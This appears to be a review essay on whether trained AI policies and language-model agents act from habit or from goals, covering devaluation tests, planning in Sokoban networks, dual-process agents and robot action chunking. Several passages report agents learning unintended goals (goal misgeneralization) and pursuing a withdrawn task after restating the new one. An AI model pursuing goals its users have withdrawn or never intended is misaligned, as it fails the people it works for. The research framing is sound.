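Making the cheese worthless would not have stopped those agents from going to the corner. A researcher might conclude that they had a habit, but reaching the corner may have been their goal. If so, the test would have devalued the wrong outcome, as De Houwer suspected had happened in the fruit game.

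Performance in training cannot always show which goal a policy has. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a network learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. It may learn to give the correct label or the label its human engineer would give. Both policies score perfectly as long as the engineer makes no mistakes, and their labels differ only on code the engineer would mislabel. The training method affects how often a policy learns the unintended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that, in grid mazes, this was more likely with standard training for the highest average reward than with methods based on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score.

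Some policies behave outside training as if they had stable preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to find an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most of the networks then went through a second stage of training with another object. The researchers then tested each of 108 networks on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. A single score for each object predicted which one a network would choose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Features of the first object still attracted networks after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them.

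The experiment cannot show whether the persistence of an early goal is a habit, though it looks a little like one. A planner with stable preferences and a learner with a cached attraction to each shape would both choose consistently. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to let the network learn that crosses had become worthless without letting it practise avoiding them. A network with fixed weights and no memory of earlier events cannot learn this.

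Whether a system's behavior counts as a habit can depend on whether the test changes the reward or the route to it. Carvalho and colleagues describe systems that store a forecast of where each choice leads, called a successor representation, and combine it with the current reward for each place. Once such a system has registered that the coin is worthless, it turns right immediately. If the designers instead wall off the left arm without changing the coin's value, the old forecast still leads from "left" to the coin, so the system turns left until it has updated the forecast. It therefore passes outcome devaluation but fails a test of sensitivity to the causal relation between action and outcome. A definition that requires goal-directed behavior to pass both tests would call the left turn a habit, even though the system uses the coin's current value in every choice.

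### Telling the agent that the coin is worthless

A policy receives instructions as input, so the goal network can respond to a new one even though its weights are fixed. When its target changes from the coin to the gem, it turns right. But it may have learned only two rules, to turn left for "coin" and right for "gem", using the target's name as another cue. Swapping the coin and the gem would help test this. A network with only those rules would go down the wrong arm, while one that used the objects' positions would find its target.

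The language-model agent raises a further difficulty because it learned from text containing a great deal about habits, rewards and perhaps overtrained rats. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a language model can produce a human-looking response by extrapolating from such text, without any process like the one in people. If the agent keeps turning left after a thousand rewarded left turns, it may be continuing a familiar story about someone acting from habit.

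Their paper proposes a devaluation experiment for AI agents to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour. One is excess habit, in which the pathway from cue to response has become too strong. The other is a deficit in goal-directed control, in which the agent has only a weak record of which response produces which outcome. The experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for a long time. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless, and tests both copies without feedback.

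| Test | Excess habit predicts | Goal-directed deficit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief with long training | Insensitivity only after long training | Similar insensitivity after both |
| Test which response earns which outcome | Knowledge intact | Knowledge impaired |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | Sensitivity returns | Sensitivity does not return |

In the silent version, the agent should encounter the worthless outcome without making the old response, just as rats learn their aversion away from the lever. It must also be able to retain what it learns, in its weights or in a record it can read.

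Schulz and Scheuber expect the first two tests to be weak for a language model, since text about habits already describes the excess-habit pattern. They propose two checks. The first is to have other language models, which took no part in the experiment, forecast the result. If they predict it correctly, the result cannot distinguish a trained habit from extrapolation. The second is to make a "told copy", an untrained copy of the agent that reads a written account of the training. If the told copy turns left as often as the trained agent, the experiment has not shown that practice had any effect beyond that of reading about it. Silencing is more informative because it changes the network but not the text the agent reads.

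Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of text-trained models had ruled out extrapolation with a test. This gap is a serious problem for using language models to learn about human compulsion. It matters less for predicting whether the agent will keep turning left, because an agent that acts out a habit goes to the same arm as an agent that has one. Even then, the explanation affects how far the behaviour should generalise. Behaviour that acts out a story about habit might weaken when the instructions are reworded, while behaviour driven by a cue pathway in the weights should depend more on the maze.

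### Agents that know better and carry on

No study reviewed here has run that experiment in full, but *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) comes close to combining overtraining with an instruction. It trained a language model on demonstrations of household tasks in a text-based simulation, then changed the task mid-episode. In one example, the new task was to put two phones in a safe. The model correctly restated the new task, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the old task required. Later in training, the model persisted with the old task more often, and its measured attention to the task description was lower.

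The behaviour grew with practice, and the model could state its new task. Both findings fit excess habit. The loss of attention fits excess habit and a weakened goal-directed route equally well. Silencing a pathway from the scene to the action might distinguish these explanations. Until someone does that, "insensitive to the task" is a safer description than "habitual".

Persistence can also build up within one conversation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulated business task in which agents had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then return to maximising profit. The newer models consistently identified the change of goal, but many kept drifting from the new one. After the 32-step phase, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently stopped drifting within 10 steps. The agents' weights had not changed, so any "practice" was in the conversation's text. Starting a new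 conversation would remove it, which makes this persistence more like the students' retrieval of their last response than like a rat's overtraining.

Benchmarks for such cases have to track what the user still wants. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) treats a task as a set of goals that a user can add to, delete from or replace, and scores the agent against the final set. An agent that pursues a withdrawn goal will often fail. But, as the paper acknowledges, the failure alone does not show that the withdrawn goal caused it, so someone has to inspect what the agent did.

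The most detailed evidence of knowledge that fails to change behaviour comes from search tasks. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents questions to answer with a search tool in up to eight actions. When the tool failed, it returned paragraphs from other questions. The researchers asked the agent whether each result was useful in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question could not influence the original.

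The agents described a failing tool's results as useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

This looks like insensitivity to contingency degradation, because searching continues after it has stopped producing anything useful. But an agent might have reasons to continue, since the tool sometimes recovered and the basic instructions did not mention the budget. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied what the agents knew. Stating the budget made the smaller models answer mostly on the last permitted action, and doubling it made them wait until the new deadline. Showing three small models a running count of useless results did not make them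 stop in response to it. The agents' expectations don't fully explain the continued searching either, since Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

The researchers tested whether stopping depended on the evidence by comparing the same step in two kinds of history. In one, every result so far had been useless, and in the other, an earlier result had been useful. An agent that was adding up the failures should stop more often in the first. Without intervention, the four open models stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often there. Success improved for all four when the surrounding software required an answer after five useless results.

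The evidence does not show that this is a habit. Nobody compared matched copies with more and less training in search, or traced a pathway from a failed result to the next query. An agent trained by reward to search kept searching to the end of its budget on 45 per cent of questions with a failing tool, but it also answered from memory after one or two searches on 27 per cent. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of a step that would turn accumulated judgements into a decision to stop. This is a third possible explanation, besides a strong cue and poor knowledge, and a devaluation test would not distinguish it from habit.

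### Every policy maps inputs to actions

Every trained policy takes an input and produces an action, so defining a habit as "a response triggered by a cue" would make every policy consist of habits, unless the definition also excludes responses that involve a representation of the result. To apply that narrower definition, a researcher has to look at what happens between the input and the action.

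The training method is a poor guide to whether a policy plans. Reinforcement learning without a model of the environment, which most researchers associate with habit, can produce a network that plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. From the network's internal activity, they could read where it would move and in which direction it would push each box. These plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and they improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

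To check that the plans controlled the moves, the researchers edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity to represent the long route. Edits to the last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively.

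*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some of the weights represent how each move changes a position, which is part of the transition model that planners use. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can form. Erasing the stored activity in the 59 channels that carry plans reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the difference in the number of channels does not fully explain the gap.

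These networks have something like the belief half of goal-directed action, because they represent what their moves will do. Whether they have the desire half is less certain, because the experiments changed the networks' plans but not the value of a target, and targets had the same value throughout training. If one target became worthless, a network with fixed weights and no input indicating the change would presumably keep planning routes to it. Its pushes toward that target would result from planning but be insensitive to the value of their outcome, so they would count as habits under the outcome-insensitivity definition but not under an S-R definition.

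More training also brought more planning, the opposite of what happened in Adams's rats. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million, and its internal plans became clearer as it became able to solve more puzzles when given extra time.

### Two networks in one agent

Some designs do contain a separate pathway to test. The agent in Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues' *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023) has two networks that receive the same inputs. One is under pressure to stay simple, and the other can override it at a cost. Training maximises

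expected reward − *λ* × [complexity of the simple network + deviation of the controlling network from it]

where *λ* sets the weight of the two costs. In simulated mazes with a cue for the current goal, only the controlling network came to use the cue. When the researchers removed that network, the agent ignored the cue and went to the destination it had visited most often in training.

They also simulated contingency degradation. Agents with longer training took longer to reduce their responding, and removing the simple network weakened this effect. The deviation term explains why. Suppose the controlling network should now press a lever only 10 per cent of the time. If the simple network presses half the time, the deviation is

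0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.37

After long training, the simple network might press 95 per cent of the time. The same restraint then gives a deviation of 2.38, so the agent's penalty for holding back is more than six times as large.

Moskovitz and colleagues did not assign the habit role to either network's inputs, so the division of labour emerged from the simulation. But they supplied two networks and a penalty on one of them, and an ordinary network may have no such division. Their explanation also relies on penalties that apply during training, so it does not show how a policy with fixed weights would respond.

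*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose habits are easier to find, because the designers wrote them in. A table pairs cues with actions and gives each pair a strength from 0 to 1. Another component predicts the results of actions and gives each action a value based on how well it serves the goal. An arbiter then adds strength and value, with weights that depend on the agent's simulated stress and fatigue. In the maze, suppose turning left has a strength of 0.9, but its value fell to 0.1 when the coin became worthless. Turning right has a value of 0.8 and no habit strength.

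| State of the agent | Weight on value | Weight on habit | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Stressed | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The calm agent turns right and the stressed one turns left. A devaluation test would find a habit only in the stressed agent, although both have the same table entry. The S-R definition is more useful here, unless it requires repetition. The agent never practised its "habits", because Bao and colleagues took the cue-action pairs from earlier studies of people.

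In other designs, habitual and goal-directed behaviour share more components. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which an internal variable called an intention feeds a single action network. Without a goal, the system draws the intention at random from a fixed distribution, and the paper calls the resulting behaviour habitual. With a goal, the system searches for an intention that should lead to it. The action network uses the same weights in both cases, so silencing it would abolish both kinds of behaviour.

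Large language models are harder still. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes. They decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, and 82.5 per cent of its moves were the best ones according to that map. Altering the model's representation of the maze in a single layer did not change its moves, but altering it in all layers at once did, at certain points in the text. The silencing test needs a cue pathway that researchers can switch off separately, and nobody has isolated one in this model.

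### Acting with and without written reasoning

Many language models can either answer immediately or write out their reasoning first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) likens the first setting to fast, automatic thought and the second to slow, deliberate thought. Comparing the two can test some features of automaticity, since researchers can assess speed and efficiency by measuring response time and computation. Unawareness is harder to apply to machines, and researchers cannot infer it merely from the absence of written reasoning.

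*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 92,000 questions that required choosing between options. Some of the models return a probability for each option in a single pass through the network. The largest of these matched or exceeded the accuracy of fast commercial language models on questions that did not involve acting as an agent, and took about a quarter of the time. A model that wrote out its reasoning was the most accurate, at about 70 times the cost of a fast one. In tasks where each decision changed what came next, small single-pass models rarely succeeded, and large open language models did best, with success rates of up to 32.9 per cent. Those two groups differ in size as well as in how they answer, so the comparison does not show what writing contributes.

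A policy can plan without writing out its reasoning, as the Sokoban network does. In GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues could decode the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time before the model had written any reasoning, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guesses. After the model had reasoned, the next move was easier to decode (66.5 per cent, up from 41.5), but sequences of five or more moves were harder. The reasoning seems to have narrowed an existing plan towards the next step.

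Written reasoning does not guarantee that behaviour follows a goal either. The model with the phone wrote down the right task and then did the wrong one. In the search experiment, a reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop searching sooner without following the evidence any better. It answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions with a failing tool, up from 11 per cent, but it also answered before seeing any real result on 47 per cent of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) suggests that models fail at long tasks partly because step-by-step reasoning can pick what looks best at each step without comparing whole sequences of steps.

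In the maze, the planner could turn right within a millisecond without writing anything, while a language-model agent could write three paragraphs about the worthless coin and still turn left. If we defined habit as acting without written reasoning, the planner's turn would count as a habit and the language model's would not.

### Many actions from one observation

Engineers already use the term "action chunking" for robot policies that output a series of movements at once. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) formally treats the whole series as a single action in one such design, and the robot carries it out without making new observations. That seems to be just what Balleine and Dezfouli mean by a chunk.

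*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) calls the number of moves a policy predicts at once the prediction horizon, and the number the robot carries out before looking again the execution horizon. It notes that the execution horizon is often much shorter. Suppose a policy predicts eight moves to reach the coin, and somebody takes the coin away after the second move. With an execution horizon of eight, the robot makes six more moves towards where the coin was. With a horizon of four it makes two more, and with a horizon of one it can change course immediately.

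So only the execution horizon is relevant to whether behaviour is insensitive to events along the way. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) offers a graded measure of this, which compares the movement a robot makes with the one the same policy would produce from a new observation at that moment. The more closely the two movements agree, the more reactive the robot is.

Chunks of this kind differ from habits in how they arise. In Dezfouli and Balleine's model, a chunk forms when long practice has shown that checking is not worth the time. A robot may have an execution horizon of eight because an engineer set it to eight, and changing it to one removes the chunk without altering any weights. Some newer systems come closer to the psychological account. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) describes a method that estimates the horizon as the robot works and shortens it when the robot is grasping or placing an object,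 since missing a change then could have serious consequences.

According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), long blind sequences are also largely confined to robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, while the best robot policies from reinforcement learning take a new observation as often as possible. The trial-and-error learner in the maze, which chooses afresh at every step, would have no habits under the chunking definition, even if it had gone to the worthless coin a thousand times. A planner that selected eight moves together would have habits within that sequence, although it would not start the sequence once it had registered that the coin was worthless.

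### What each label lets us predict

The labels support different predictions, and each depends on what researchers have actually established about the policy.

| What researchers have established | What they can expect | What they cannot infer |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour survived a valid devaluation of one result | It will probably survive again in similar situations | That no other result controls it |
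| A pathway that bypasses the result drives the response | Blocking the pathway or removing the cue should weaken the response | Which new inputs will act as the same cue |
| The system acts quickly, without written reasoning | It will be cheap to run and may do well on familiar choices | That it has no plan |
| It carries out many movements before looking again | It will miss changes during that time | That it will start when the final result is worthless |
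| It adjusts to the value of a result and to how its actions produce it | It may find another route if the usual one is blocked | That it will adjust equally well everywhere, or that this was the goal its designers intended |

A habitual policy is not necessarily harmless or simple. A cue may trigger a long, competent sequence of actions, and a network can respond to unfamiliar objects as if they were the cue it was trained on. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour, so a network trained on a red cross would be more likely to pursue a blue cross than a red ring, a preference that nobody could have predicted just from knowing the policy was a habit.

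"Goal-directed" needs similar care because AI researchers also use the term in another sense. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully an agent uses its abilities on a given task, from 0 for random performance to 1 for full use. If an agent's abilities would let it finish 80 per cent of a set of mazes and random moves would finish 20 per cent, it scores 0.5 for finishing 50 per cent, which is halfway between the two. The trial-and-error learner would score 1 in the original maze because it always takes the best arm it knows, but we couldn't tell from that score that it will keep turning left after the coin loses its value.

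One policy can also receive both labels in the same maze. GPT-OSS-20B collected a key and opened a door on every run in which the door blocked its way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key on 17 per cent of runs. They conjecture that training had linked keys with progress in games. Picking up the key could be a cue-triggered response, or the model could have been pursuing the key in case it proved useful. A first step towards distinguishing these explanations would be to tell the model that it will lose points for picking up the key, and then to move the key so that collecting it requires a detour.
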